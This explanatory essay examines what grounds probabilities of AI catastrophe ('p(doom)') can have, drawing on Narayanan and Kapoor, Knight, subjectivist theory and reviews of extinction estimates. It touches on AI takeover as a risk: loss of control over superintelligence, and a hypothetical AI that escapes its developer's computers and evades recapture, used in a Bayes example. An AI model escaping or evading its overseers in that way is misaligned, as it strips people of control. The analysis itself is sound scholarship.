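# Inductive, deductive and subjective grounds for probabilities of AI catastrophe

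## What a probability of AI catastrophe claims, and what could support it

An AI catastrophe is an outcome in which artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss of human power. Researchers, company leaders and forecasters have estimated the probability of one, and people in the AI industry call such an estimate p(doom), short for "probability of doom". The estimates vary enormously. The AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has given 99.99% (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*), while Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Much of the argument over these figures concerns their grounds, meaning whatever a forecaster can offer a sceptic to support a number.

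That argument reached a wide public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a post on X that accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), backed Coxon on 8 September. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", he wrote, putting his own estimate at ">10% within the next decade". Hubinger also said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, under human control. He called the risk from existing models low and did not explain how extinction would happen, GDN Online reported.

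The economist and writer Tim Harford questioned the basis for the figure in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), asking, "What would a sensible estimate even look like?" The journalist Amanda Shendruk, in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and cited in support *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. That essay remains the fullest case against using such numbers in government. Some people who give the numbers accept much of this criticism. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, puts the risk at 10% to 20%, but he told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess", as Scribner reports.

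### Outcome, period and safeguards

A probability of "doom" can be judged right or wrong only if it specifies the event, because the word covers several. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three. Extinction means that every living human has died. Irreversible civilizational collapse means that humanity has permanently lost the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable future, though people may survive. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost its influence over where civilization goes and any realistic way of regaining it, though people may still live in comfort. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that evidence that AI could cause severe disruption is not nearly enough to show that it could cause any of these.

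Estimates depend on which event is being estimated. Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, reports that Hubinger had earlier put the chance of "existential risk from AI" at around 80%. This may be consistent with his September figure of "more than 10%", which is only a floor. Existential risk also usually includes disempowerment and collapse as well as extinction, and the older figure, as Wright reports it, has no end date. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a range of 10% to 25%. Shendruk lists it under a definition of p(doom) as human extinction, while Scribner presents it as the chance of "a catastrophic outcome", which could be a much milder event. Some wordings leave the event undefined. Benthall (2026) took his title, *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, from a phrase he credits to Samuel Marks,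 and asked which outcomes are as bad as extinction. Without an answer, a forecaster could count almost any disaster as fulfilling the prediction.

"Catastrophic" can also mean something far less severe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, and counted an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of such an outcome within five years. This resembles Hubinger's figure but refers to a death toll about eight thousand times smaller.

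A probability of catastrophe depends on the period it covers as much as on the event. The blogger Scott Alexander has put the chance that AI extinguishes humanity at between one in five and one in three, but Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, notes that he gave no dates. If the danger were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would come to about 1% a year, 4% over four years and 54% by 2100. This is only an illustration, since nobody in the dispute believes the danger is constant. In criticising Hubinger's number, Shendruk restated his "next decade" as "by 2030", which makes the claim considerably more alarming. Dated forecasts avoid this problem. Harford describes a project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems put the chance that AI kills around a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

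The third requirement is an assumption about what people will do to prevent a catastrophe, since their efforts affect whether one happens. An estimate may average over everything governments and companies might do, or it may assume they do nothing new. Hubinger's sentence contains no such condition. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) added one, presenting the figure as the risk "without proper safeguards". Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in the same week, did make a conditional claim. He expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment. Axios printed his remark alongside Hubinger's, but someone could accept Christiano's claim and still think catastrophe unlikely, because they expect the alignment work to succeed or superintelligence to arrive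 late.

### Conditional probability and Bayes' rule

Conditional probability makes the difference exact. The probability of C given S, written P(C | S), is the share of the probability of S that also belongs to C, or P(C and S) divided by P(S). Let C be a catastrophe within ten years and S the adoption of strong safeguards. The overall probability is then an average of two conditional ones:

P(C) = P(C | S) × P(S) + P(C | not S) × P(not S)

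A forecaster might think strong safeguards are 70% likely, and put the chance of catastrophe at 4% with them and 24% without them. Her overall probability of catastrophe would be 0.04 × 0.7 + 0.24 × 0.3, or 10%. Another forecaster might also report 10%, but because he expects no strong safeguards and thinks catastrophe is 10% likely without them. A minister who asked both for the chance of catastrophe if the government does nothing would get 24% from the first and 10% from the second.

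The same distinction appears in work on arms-control agreements for AI. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) starts from survey answers that allow for international coordination, and reasons that the probability without it would presumably be higher. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts about two scenarios. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines "business as usual" as organizations and governments continuing existing practices without adding new measures specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to address the risks. The number of risks above the 10% line fell from 18 in the first scenario to five in the second.

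Choosing a baseline is harder for AI than for a natural hazard. A reader's comment beneath Narayanan and Kapoor's essay compares AI with asteroids. Forecasters can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact without considering human action, then estimate how much a deflection mission would reduce it. AI, however, doesn't exist without human action, and companies try to make their systems controllable anyway because customers want products that do as they ask. Forecasters can still stipulate a baseline, as Saeri and colleagues did, so the reader's conclusion that probabilities are useless here seems too strong. But two experts may interpret "existing practices" quite differently in a field that changes this fast.

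A conditional probability also does not by itself show the effect of a policy. Governments might adopt strict safeguards mainly when the danger has become obvious, so catastrophe could be more common in futures with safeguards even though the safeguards help. Forecasting how one event would affect the chances of another is also less well tested than forecasting whether a single event will happen. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists such questions among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters, giving the example of how a Democratic election victory would affect the chances of a stock market crash, as opposed to whether the Democrats will win.

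Conditional probability also governs how evidence should change a number. A forecaster begins with a prior, the probability held before a given piece of evidence comes in. Bayes' rule turns it into the probability afterwards:

P(C | E) = P(E | C) × P(C) / P(E)

Suppose a forecaster's prior for catastrophe is 10%, and E is the news that an AI system has escaped its developer's computers and evaded recapture for a month. The forecaster judges E 60% likely if the world is heading for catastrophe and 20% likely if it is not. The probability of E is therefore 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 24%. Catastrophe accounts for 6 of those 24 points, so the estimate rises to 25%. A second forecaster agrees about the 60% and the 20% but starts from a prior of 0.1%, and ends up at 0.3%, lower by a factor of more than eighty. Bayes' rule determines how far each should update but not which prior to start from, and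 for an event with no precedent the result depends mostly on the prior.

### What "probability" means, and what grounds a number has

Philosophers have given at least four accounts of what a probability is. Frequentists such as Richard von Mises define it as the share of cases in a long series that turn out a certain way. Karl Popper took it to be a physical tendency, like the bias of a loaded die, which exists even if nobody throws the die. John Maynard Keynes treated it as a logical relation, the degree to which a body of evidence supports a conclusion. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti understood it as a person's degree of belief, also called a credence or personal probability.

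None of these accounts determines what grounds a particular number has. A doctor may tell a patient that an operation carries a 3% risk of death and mean it purely as a degree of belief, but base that belief on a frequency of 30 deaths in 1,000 similar operations. Another doctor might mean exactly the same thing by "3%" and base it only on a feeling about the patient.

Hubinger's words, "I personally think", suggest a degree of belief, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines p(doom) in general as a subjective probability with no standard method of calculation. Shendruk is therefore right that the figure is not a statistic, but it does not follow that it is a meaningless prediction. Someone with a credence of 10% considers the event about as likely as drawing the one black ball from an urn of ten, and that belief is intelligible however it was formed. Defenders usually reply that p(doom)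 is "only a credence", which explains what the number means but gives nobody else a reason to share it.

The engineer Jake Gold makes the complaint more carefully in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026). He grants that technical people usefully attach probabilities to uncertain beliefs in order to compare and update them. But he objects that members of the public who hear "10%" from the head of an alignment team assume it reflects expertise and evidence, when no data or model lies behind it. Axios similarly found that 10% can be shorthand inside a laboratory for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented, while people outside hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance of disaster for the next generation of aircraft. In aviation, that sort of figure normally comes from tests and accident records. To prevent this misreading,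 Saeri and colleagues note that their percentages summarise expert belief and are not calibrated real-world frequencies.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay in July 2024, two years before Hubinger's post. Their argument has five steps:

1. A government that acts on a probability owes the public a justification that sceptics can assess.
2. A forecaster has only three known ways of convincing a sceptic: the frequency of similar events in the past ("inductive" estimation), a calculation from a model of how the event comes about ("deductive" estimation), and personal judgment ("subjective" estimation).
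3. Estimates of AI extinction have neither of the first two supports, because no past event is similar enough and no theory of AI development is reliable enough.
4. Judgment adds no support of its own. It merely spares the forecaster the need to explain.
5. These estimates should therefore not guide public policy.

The first step is the claim that a legitimate government must justify policies that bind people who disagree with them. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a horse race. Someone who offers odds on the Kentucky Derby does not need to give reasons, because listeners can ignore the odds. People cannot opt out of a government policy in the same way. A policy may also affect people unequally, as when restrictions on the open release of AI models hurt some companies but not others.

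The second step is cautiously worded. Narayanan and Kapoor write of "basically only three known ways" for a forecaster to persuade a sceptic, so a fourth would be a counterexample. One candidate is the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when nothing known favours one over another. Narayanan and Kapoor add that all three ways require the forecaster and sceptic to agree on some assumptions about the world that neither can prove. A ground in their sense is therefore something that persuades a sceptic who already shares some of the forecaster's assumptions.

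The fourth step also assumes that a forecaster's track record does not support a probability of extinction. A forecaster who cannot show a method might still point to a record of accurate predictions, and people do trust such records in geopolitics. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at predicting elections need not carry over to extinction, and that ordinary scoring could not expose a forecaster who habitually overestimates very rare events. If that reply failed, a track record could support a forecaster's judgment, and the conclusion would no longer follow. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook is relevant here because its forecasts include losses of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. People can observe such losses, and Harford suggests they might be evidence about the larger risks.

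Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion is narrower than its use in the dispute of autumn 2026 suggests. They do not object in principle to giving unique events a probability. They call their argument empirical and allow that better evidence could in theory change their verdict, though they do not expect it to. They accept extinction forecasting as academic work and do not ask forecasters to stop publishing, but they want each forecast published with an explanation of its method and evidence. Recht (2026) goes further in *The Doom Franchise*, arguing, with reference to the scholar Sheila Jasanoff, that quantified forecasts turn political choices into technical ones and so exclude most of the people affected. He extends this objection to climate simulations, which do have models behind them, so a good enough model would not resolve it, though it would resolve Narayanan and Kapoor's.

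They also accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. For example, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, describes joining the scientific advisory panel of a new AI safety institute while unsure how much to worry. If mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1%, he reasons, the expected number of lives saved would exceed eight million. He also wonders whether, if he came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years, he could face his young grandson without making a big effort to reduce it. He can use his own credence to answer that question because the time he would give up is his own.

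The argument also doesn't show that the risk is small, because if the estimates lack grounds, so do the low ones. Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless assert that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and leave the argument for this to a later essay. Another reader objected in the comments that the uncertainty applies to both sides. This objection has merit, because a claim about what a policy would probably do needs grounds as much as Hubinger's does. Narayanan and Kapoor's general defence is that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That is a reason to ask more of those who advocate restriction, but it doesn't support the claim that restriction would increase the risk.

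The labels "inductive" and "deductive" have a looser sense in this argument than in logic. Logicians call an argument deductive when true premises would guarantee its conclusion, and inductive when they would only make it more credible. An insurer who has seen 50 accidents among 1,000 similar drivers, and who treats the next driver as a random member of that group, can deduce a 5% risk in the strict sense. Narayanan and Kapoor would still call the estimate inductive. Their example of a partly deductive estimate, the risk from large asteroids, draws on thousands of observed small impacts. The categories differ in where the number comes from, so "frequency-based", "model-based" and "judgment-based" are more exact names. The economist Frank Knight drew a similar threefold division in 1921, under other names.

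## Where the threefold division comes from

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, asked why businesses make profits when competition ought to push prices down to costs. He argued that change alone cannot explain profit, because firms that foresaw a change would already have allowed for it in what they pay for labour and materials. Chance cannot explain it either if people know the odds. A fairly constant share of a champagne maker's bottles burst, so the maker treats the breakage as a cost and passes it on to customers. An insurer can treat fire losses the same way because it covers thousands of buildings, although the owner of a single building cannot. Knight concluded that profit must come from a kind of uncertainty that nobody can pool into a fixed cost, and he sorted probability judgments into three types to isolate it.

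### Knight's three types

Knight's example of *a priori* probability is a perfect die. Anyone who knows that the die is perfect can find the chance of a six by counting, because one of the six equally probable faces is a six. Knight thought it would be "merely ridiculous" to throw the die a few hundred thousand times to check. His definition requires cases that are identical except for factors that are "really indeterminate". A person must know that there is no reason for one face to come up more than another, not merely be unaware of one.

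The chance that a building will burn is a *statistical* probability. Nobody can break a fire down into equally probable alternatives and count them, so insurers tabulate how many similar buildings burned in the past. The resulting rate is reliable only to the extent that the buildings are alike. Knight repeats a statistician's warning about American soldiers in the Philippines, who had a lower death rate than the general population of the United States. This didn't show that the Philippines were healthier, since the general population also includes infants and the very old. Insurers deal with this problem by dividing buildings into narrower classes and using some judgment to adjust the rate for a particular building's circumstances.

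Knight called the remaining type *estimates*, where there is "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". For example, a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory works through whatever figures he has, but his situation is too particular for him to find enough similar cases to tabulate. Knight noticed that the manufacturer judges how the expansion will turn out and, separately, how far to trust that opinion. He may express that trust as a fraction, such as three chances in four, which then looks exactly like a probability. Knight agreed to call it one only because he saw no hope of changing the usage.

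He also used an urn of red and black balls to show how an estimate differs from both calculation and ignorance. Someone who has counted the balls knows the exact probability of drawing a red one. Someone who has looked inside without counting can estimate it. A third person, who knows only that the urn holds both colours, has no basis for an estimate, although Knight conceded that this person, if forced to bet, would have to treat the colours as equally likely.

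### Degrees of likeness and records of error

Knight thought the boundary between statistical probabilities and estimates was blurred. No group of buildings is perfectly uniform, and probably no judgment entirely lacks a basis of comparison. He saw "all gradations" between these extremes. Anyone can form a class by accepting a loose enough similarity, so the manufacturer could look up what share of past factory expansions succeeded. Knight found it hard to imagine anyone acting on that figure, but he allowed that the method might have some validity in other situations.

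Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this point. They call the lack of a reference class for AI extinction a matter of degree, and describe a spectrum from coin tosses through car accidents to geopolitical events, with the past becoming a poorer guide at each stage. Yet they also write that for AI "there is no reference class". On Knight's account, this can only mean that the available classes are too loose to be of much use. A critic has to show that by examining particular classes and the rates they give.

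Another of Knight's points has held up less well. He thought the only way to find out how reliable an estimate is was to tabulate instances, which turns it into a statistical probability. But the instances can be other judgments by the same person, and need not resemble the event in question. Suppose a forecaster has said "10%" about 200 past events, and 40 of them happened. An observer who hears her say "10%" again can reasonably read her judgment as 20%, and can defend the correction by pointing to that frequency.

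So the line between judgment and frequency depends partly on whether anyone has kept a record of how past judgments turned out. Knight thought that people rely on such records constantly, mostly without writing them down, when they decide whom to hire and whom to trust. He added that they rate a person's judgment within "a more or less defined field of prediction". That qualification anticipates Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that a good record of forecasting elections is little evidence of skill at forecasting extinction. But in his next chapter, Knight wrote that a record mixes the steady quality of someone's judgment with accidents that vary from one decision to the next, and that nobody can fully separate the two. He had gone further in his summary in the earlier chapter, where he called it meaningless to speak of an objective probability that a judgment is correct. This is hard to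 reconcile with what he had just written about tabulating instances. The passage on tabulation has aged better, since forecasting tournaments now score thousands of predictions in the way he described.

Later writers mostly dropped the three types and kept a division into two, which Knight introduced in the following chapter. He used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure, by calculation or from statistics, and "uncertainty" for what they cannot measure. Townsend, Hunt and Rady (2024), in *Chance, probability, and uncertainty at the edge of human reasoning*, trace this division to a logic textbook by James Creighton, who taught Knight at Cornell. Creighton recommended splitting an ambiguous term into A and not-A, but warned that the split does not explain what not-A is. On this reading, "unmeasurable" was a label, and Knight's real account of uncertainty is the threefold classification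 that most readers skip.

Knight, whom some cite against probabilities of extinction, cared about measurability because people can pool measurable risks. He wrote that when a person faces only a single case, whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to their conduct. But he added that sensible people rarely treat a case as isolated, because they expect to face other gambles of similar size, and some of the gains and losses will cancel out. The one exception he allowed was a decision that put someone's whole fortune or life at stake. Human extinction would be such an exception for everyone at once, since no later gambles could make up for it. A 10% chance of extinction would be no easier to insure against if it were as measurable as the roll of a fair die. Knight's economics therefore gives little reason to treat a well-grounded probability of extinction differently from a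 poorly grounded one. Narayanan and Kapoor give a separate reason, which is that governments owe the public a justification.

### The reply from personal probability

Ramsey, de Finetti and the statistician Leonard Savage rejected the idea that some events have no measurable probability. In their view, a person's choices reveal how strongly she believes in any event. Suppose she would pay at most £3 for a ticket that pays £100 if a certain building burns down this year. Her degree of belief that it will burn down is then 3%. She could price a ticket on the failure of the manufacturer's new factory in the same way, although nobody has statistics for it. According to *De Finetti on Uncertainty*, this makes risk and uncertainty indistinguishable. Savage's work of 1954 did most to persuade economists. According to *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*,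 he made a compelling case that people should behave as though their beliefs were personal probabilities, and economists then treated their theory of rational choice as covering uncertainty as well as risk.

Knight could have accepted much of this. He had written that practically all decisions rest on opinions, and that people act on what they believe the chances to be, wherever the belief came from. He disagreed with the subjectivists about whether anyone could check the number against a group of cases. The price of a ticket doesn't show whether they could, because the same £3 could be based on fifty years of records or on a bad feeling about the wiring, as with the two doctors who both said 3%. The subjectivist reply therefore refutes Knight if he meant that people have no degrees of belief about unique events, but it doesn't refute his distinction as a claim about the grounds for those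 beliefs.

De Finetti did have an account of how degrees of belief come to match frequencies. Galavotti, in *The notion of subjective probability*, credits his idea of exchangeability with closing the gap between the two, and treats de Finetti (1937), in *La prévision*, as the work that completed the subjective theory. A person regards a set of cases as exchangeable if their order makes no difference to her, so that she gives the same probability to any two sequences with the same number of fires. Imagine two people who both see houses in this way. One starts out as if she had already seen one fire among two houses, so her initial probability is 50%. The other starts as if he had seen one among 100, which gives 1%. They then learn that 300 houses out of 10,000 burned:

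(1 + 300) / (2 + 10,000) = 3.01%

(1 + 300) / (100 + 10,000) = 2.98%

They now almost agree, and a sceptic who started somewhere else would end up close to them too, unless he began with an extremely firm opinion. Without any houses to observe, they would still be at 50% and 1%, and the theory would give no grounds for calling either of them mistaken. Betting arguments for coherence require each person's probabilities to fit together, but they give no reason to prefer one person's probabilities to the other's. Each of them must also decide which cases are exchangeable, which is very nearly Knight's problem of deciding which cases are alike. For AI catastrophe, there are no past cases to bring forecasters' probabilities closer together, and forecasters disagree about which substitutes to use.

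Extinction creates a further difficulty for the ticket. Nobody would be alive to collect the £100, so a rational buyer might pay nothing for it even if she thought extinction likely. The forecasting site Metaculus ran into this problem with a question on human extinction. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reports that the site could not reward correct answers and simply asked people to take part "in good faith". The paper also mentions a proposal to trade spaces in survival shelters instead, which might work for a catastrophe with survivors but not for extinction. We may still learn something about a forecaster's beliefs from her other choices, such as what she works on or how she saves, though much less exactly than from a price.

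De Finetti would also have objected to describing p(doom) as a guess about an objective probability. In *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, Berkovitz explains that de Finetti rejected this view of subjective probabilities because he thought objective probabilities made no sense. Narayanan and Kapoor call these forecasts guesses, and one of their arguments about track records imagines a forecaster who knows the "true" probability of every event. De Finetti would not have accepted that such probabilities exist, but their practical worry does not depend on them, because anyone can ask how often events happen after a forecaster has given them a 1% chance. Economists never fully settled the dispute either. In *On measurable uncertainty and the fight for taking uncertainty seriously in economics*, Zappia studies writers who denied that Savage had made uncertainty measurable.

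### Reviews of extinction estimates

Researchers who study human extinction mostly sided with the subjectivists, partly out of necessity. Rowe and Beard (2018) observe in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* that almost everyone in the field accepts probabilities as degrees of belief, since humanity has no record of its own extinctions from which to calculate a frequency. Researchers still had to work out how to form degrees of belief that others would have reason to take seriously.

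In *Evaluating Methods for Estimating Existential Risks*, the risk researchers Tonn and Stiefel (2013) argued that commissions and individual researchers had called the risk of human extinction high without using a rigorous method suited to estimating it. They compared seven methods. In the simplest, an assessor reflects on the whole question and states a number. In more elaborate ones, the assessor splits the risk into separate threats, or imagines extinction scenarios and judges what share of possible futures they represent. The most demanding methods need a network of linked causes or heavy computer simulation of possible worlds. Tonn and Stiefel judged the methods on criteria including effort, transparency, credibility with policymakers and accuracy in other fields, and recommended combining the methods.

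Beard, Rowe and Fox looked at what researchers had actually done. They collected 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard and sorted the methods into four families:

- *Analytical approaches* reason from general principles without specific evidence about a hazard. The best known is the doomsday argument, which infers how long humanity is likely to last from our own place in its history.
- *Modelling-based approaches* include extrapolation from historical data, fault trees (diagrams of how component failures combine into the failure of a whole system), networks of conditional probabilities, and existing scientific models adapted to extreme cases.
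- *Subjective approaches* report the opinion of one person or the average opinion of several.
- *Structured and deliberative approaches* also start from opinion but organize it, for example by giving more weight to better forecasters or by having experts revise their answers after seeing one another's reasons.

Of the 66 sources in their review, 45% relied at least in part on somebody's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. Every source on AI was in this group. Most forecasts of AI risk simply averaged the answers to a survey, but the AI sources also included a fault tree by Seth Baum, Anthony Barrett and Roman Yampolskiy, which relied on opinion only in part. A fault tree shows how a failure could come about, but someone still has to put a probability on each branch. The review supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the AI estimates, at least for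 work published before 2020, and it was written by researchers who want to see extinction risks quantified.

Beard and colleagues give less support to the idea that judgment is always the weakest ground. They rated each method for rigour, meaning how well it uses the limited evidence available. They scored extrapolation and simple models "low", individual opinion "low/medium" and surveys "medium". These ratings are themselves informal judgments, but they rest on specific cases. In one, two teams used the same simple model to estimate the chance that laboratory research on influenza would start a pandemic. The model multiplies the probability of a laboratory infection by the probability that biosecurity then fails. The teams' answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. In another case, a person estimating the probability of nuclear war openly selected his evidence to avoid seeming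 alarmist. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that forecasts of AI extinction in a 2022 tournament differed by a factor of at least 100. Such a spread does not show that the forecasters lacked a model, since people using the same model can also disagree widely.

Beard and colleagues also saw large differences among methods that rely on judgment. They rated structured elicitation "high/medium" for rigour and specifically recommended it for AI. In one such method, the Delphi technique, developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, experts answer a set of questions, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Outliers have to defend their positions. David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risk, used a less formal version with specialists in infectious disease. He asked how likely it was that a natural disease would kill a billion people, and they disputed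 that this could ever happen. He reminded them of other natural catastrophes, asked for a fundamental reason why disease should be different, and had them work out what properties such a disease would need. Most then gave fairly similar answers. One still called it impossible, but now on the grounds that public health measures would always be enough to stop it.

A sceptic can examine that reason, look for past epidemics in which public health measures failed, and adjust the estimate accordingly. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that judgment merely spares a forecaster the need to explain. Asking forecasters for their reasons can make their judgments considerably easier to challenge, but it cannot create evidence. In the 2022 tournament, few participants changed their minds about AI, even after months of argument and with money on offer for persuading others.

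The two reviews disagree about whether to combine the results of several methods. Tonn and Stiefel would give all the results to a panel of experts, who would then form an overall judgment. Beard and colleagues feared that this would blend distinct perspectives into one and introduce new biases, so they preferred to match the method to the purpose. Rowe and Beard had earlier pointed out that a government ranking its priorities may only need to know which of two dangers is more likely, whereas an insurer needs an accurate figure. Some well-known probabilities of extinction come from people who had other aims. The economist Nicholas Stern, for example, wanted one so that he could decide how heavily to discount future benefits in his review of climate change. People can easily end up using such a number in an argument that needs a much better estimate.

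### How the categories line up

Narayanan and Kapoor do not cite Knight, and their scheme is less like his than it first appears, because the two schemes classify different things. Knight asked how alike the cases are, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor ask what a forecaster can say to convince a sceptic. Beard and colleagues sorted the procedures that researchers follow.

The largest mismatch concerns models. Knight's a priori probability and "deductive" estimation both involve calculation without a table of past outcomes, so the first looks like the ancestor of the second. But the calculation for a die only counts equally likely cases, without describing how a throw unfolds. An asteroid model has to describe how an impact unfolds, so it combines the observed frequency of small impacts with physical assumptions about how much dust a large one would throw up. Knight had no separate category for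 such models and mentioned only that theory can supplement statistics to a small degree.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main illustration of a deductive estimate is closer to the die. Sherlock Holmes announces that he has a two-thirds chance of catching a suspect, who is searching for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon. Holmes gets the list of possible hiding places from his theory of what the suspect is doing. To turn the list into a probability, he also has to assume that each bust is equally likely to hold the jewel, which does not follow from the theory.

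Frequencies are also hard to classify. Beard and colleagues group extrapolation from past events with the models because nobody can observe human extinction directly. Any frequency they use therefore needs an assumption to connect it to extinction. The table shows the closest matches.

| Ground in Narayanan and Kapoor | Closest type in Knight | Closest methods in Beard and colleagues | Where the match fails |
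|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency-based ("inductive") | Statistical probability | Extrapolation from historical data | Beard and colleagues class extrapolation as a form of modelling |
| Model-based ("deductive") | None | Fault trees, networks of conditional probabilities, adapted scientific models | A priori probability counts equal cases, while these models trace causes |
| Judgment-based ("subjective") | Estimates | Individual opinion, surveys, structured elicitation | Knight's estimates become statistical once someone tabulates the judge's errors; Beard and colleagues rate structured elicitation well above bare opinion |
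| None, though the Holmes example comes close | A priori probability | Analytical approaches, in part | The doomsday argument treats places in human history as equal cases, but Knight required positive knowledge that cases are equal |

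## Frequencies and the search for a reference class

A frequency-based estimate uses the share of past cases in which something happened as the probability that it will happen in the next case. The past cases are the reference class. In 1662 the London merchant John Graunt worked out from parish death records that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay about p(doom), points out that anyone who doubted him could do the same sums from the same records.

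Car insurers work in the same way. If 5% of an insurer's drivers in a city had an accident last year, it can estimate a new customer's risk there at 5%, then refine the figure using the rates for drivers of her age or with her type of car. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the estimate might vary by about 20% depending on which past data the insurer uses. The estimate might then be 4% or 6%, and the insurer can stay in business with either.

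### One case, many classes

The reference class problem arises because everyone belongs to many classes, and the rates in those classes often disagree. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, use the example of a rodeo where 99% of the crowd got in without paying. The rate was only 10% among the former Boy Scouts in the crowd and a third among the Canadians. Alfred is both. The usual advice is to use the narrowest class that fits him, but he is the only Canadian former Boy Scout there, so that class has nobody else to count. Neither of the two wider classes lies inside the other, and the figures give no reason to prefer one.

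Roth and Tolbert argue that insurers avoid most of the reference class problem because they make so many predictions. Suppose two statistical models fit an insurer's records equally well, but one gives a group of 2,000 customers a 9% risk of an accident in the next year and the other gives them 3%. The insurer can wait a year and count the accidents. About 180 would support the first model and about 60 the second, and at least one of the models will need correcting. With a single customer, a year of driving provides almost no evidence about which model is right. A forecast of AI catastrophe has the same problem. If two forecasters get 9% and 3% from different reference classes, they have no large group of civilizations on which to compare their methods.

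The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the problem also arises for people who don't define probability as a frequency. Anyone who treats probability as a physical tendency has to say which arrangement has the tendency, and a driver may have one tendency to crash on wet roads and another at night. Anyone who treats it as a logical relation has to say which evidence the conclusion is related to. Someone who treats it as a degree of belief can avoid the problem only by requiring only coherence, which permits almost any number. If she also wants her beliefs to match known frequencies, she has to decide which ones. Hájek concluded that probabilities are fundamentally conditional. Alfred has one probability of having paid given that he was a Scout and another given that he is Canadian, and there may be no further fact about "the" probability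 that he paid.

Cosmos Institute applies the argument to AI. A forecaster might describe extinction by AI as a new technology going wrong, as a catastrophe for a species, or as an unprecedented change in the nature of intelligence. Each description suggests a different probability, and Cosmos Institute sees "no principled way to choose between them". That is a little too strong, because a forecaster has good reason to reject a class that leaves out something everyone considers relevant, just as an insurer would reject one that ignored a driver's drinking. But every relevant fact she adds shrinks the class, and for AI the class is empty long before she has added them all.

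### What a clean record can show

No AI has yet caused a catastrophe, so the frequency to date is zero. Zero is a poor estimate, because a drug that harmed nobody in a small trial may still be dangerous. Statisticians ask instead how high the true rate could be before the clean record became surprising. Suppose that trials are independent and that the event has the same chance p in each. The chance of getting through n trials without it is (1 − p)^n. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* shows how to find the upper bound for p. With the usual 95% confidence, we set that expression equal to 0.05 and solve:

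p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If 600 patients take a drug and none has liver failure, the upper bound is 3/600, or one in 200. Any higher rate would have produced at least one case more than 95% of the time. Drug-safety specialists call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators want companies to use it, although it can make a side effect that nobody has seen look more common than it is. A forecaster who wants a single best estimate from a record with no events, rather than a bound, needs a further assumption, such as the one behind Laplace's rule of succession.

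The bound for AI is very loose. Researchers founded the field in 1956, and 70 years without a catastrophe give an upper bound of about 4% a year. Hubinger's figure, which is about 1% a year if the rate is constant, is well below that. Ruling it out would take nearly 290 years without a catastrophe.

The years are also not comparable trials, since nobody thinks the programs of 1960 could have taken over the world. If a forecaster counts only the four years since ChatGPT came out, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 53% a year. If they count only years in which superintelligence existed, there are no trials and the bound is 100%. So the fact that AI has not killed everyone yet is almost no evidence against Hubinger's figure.

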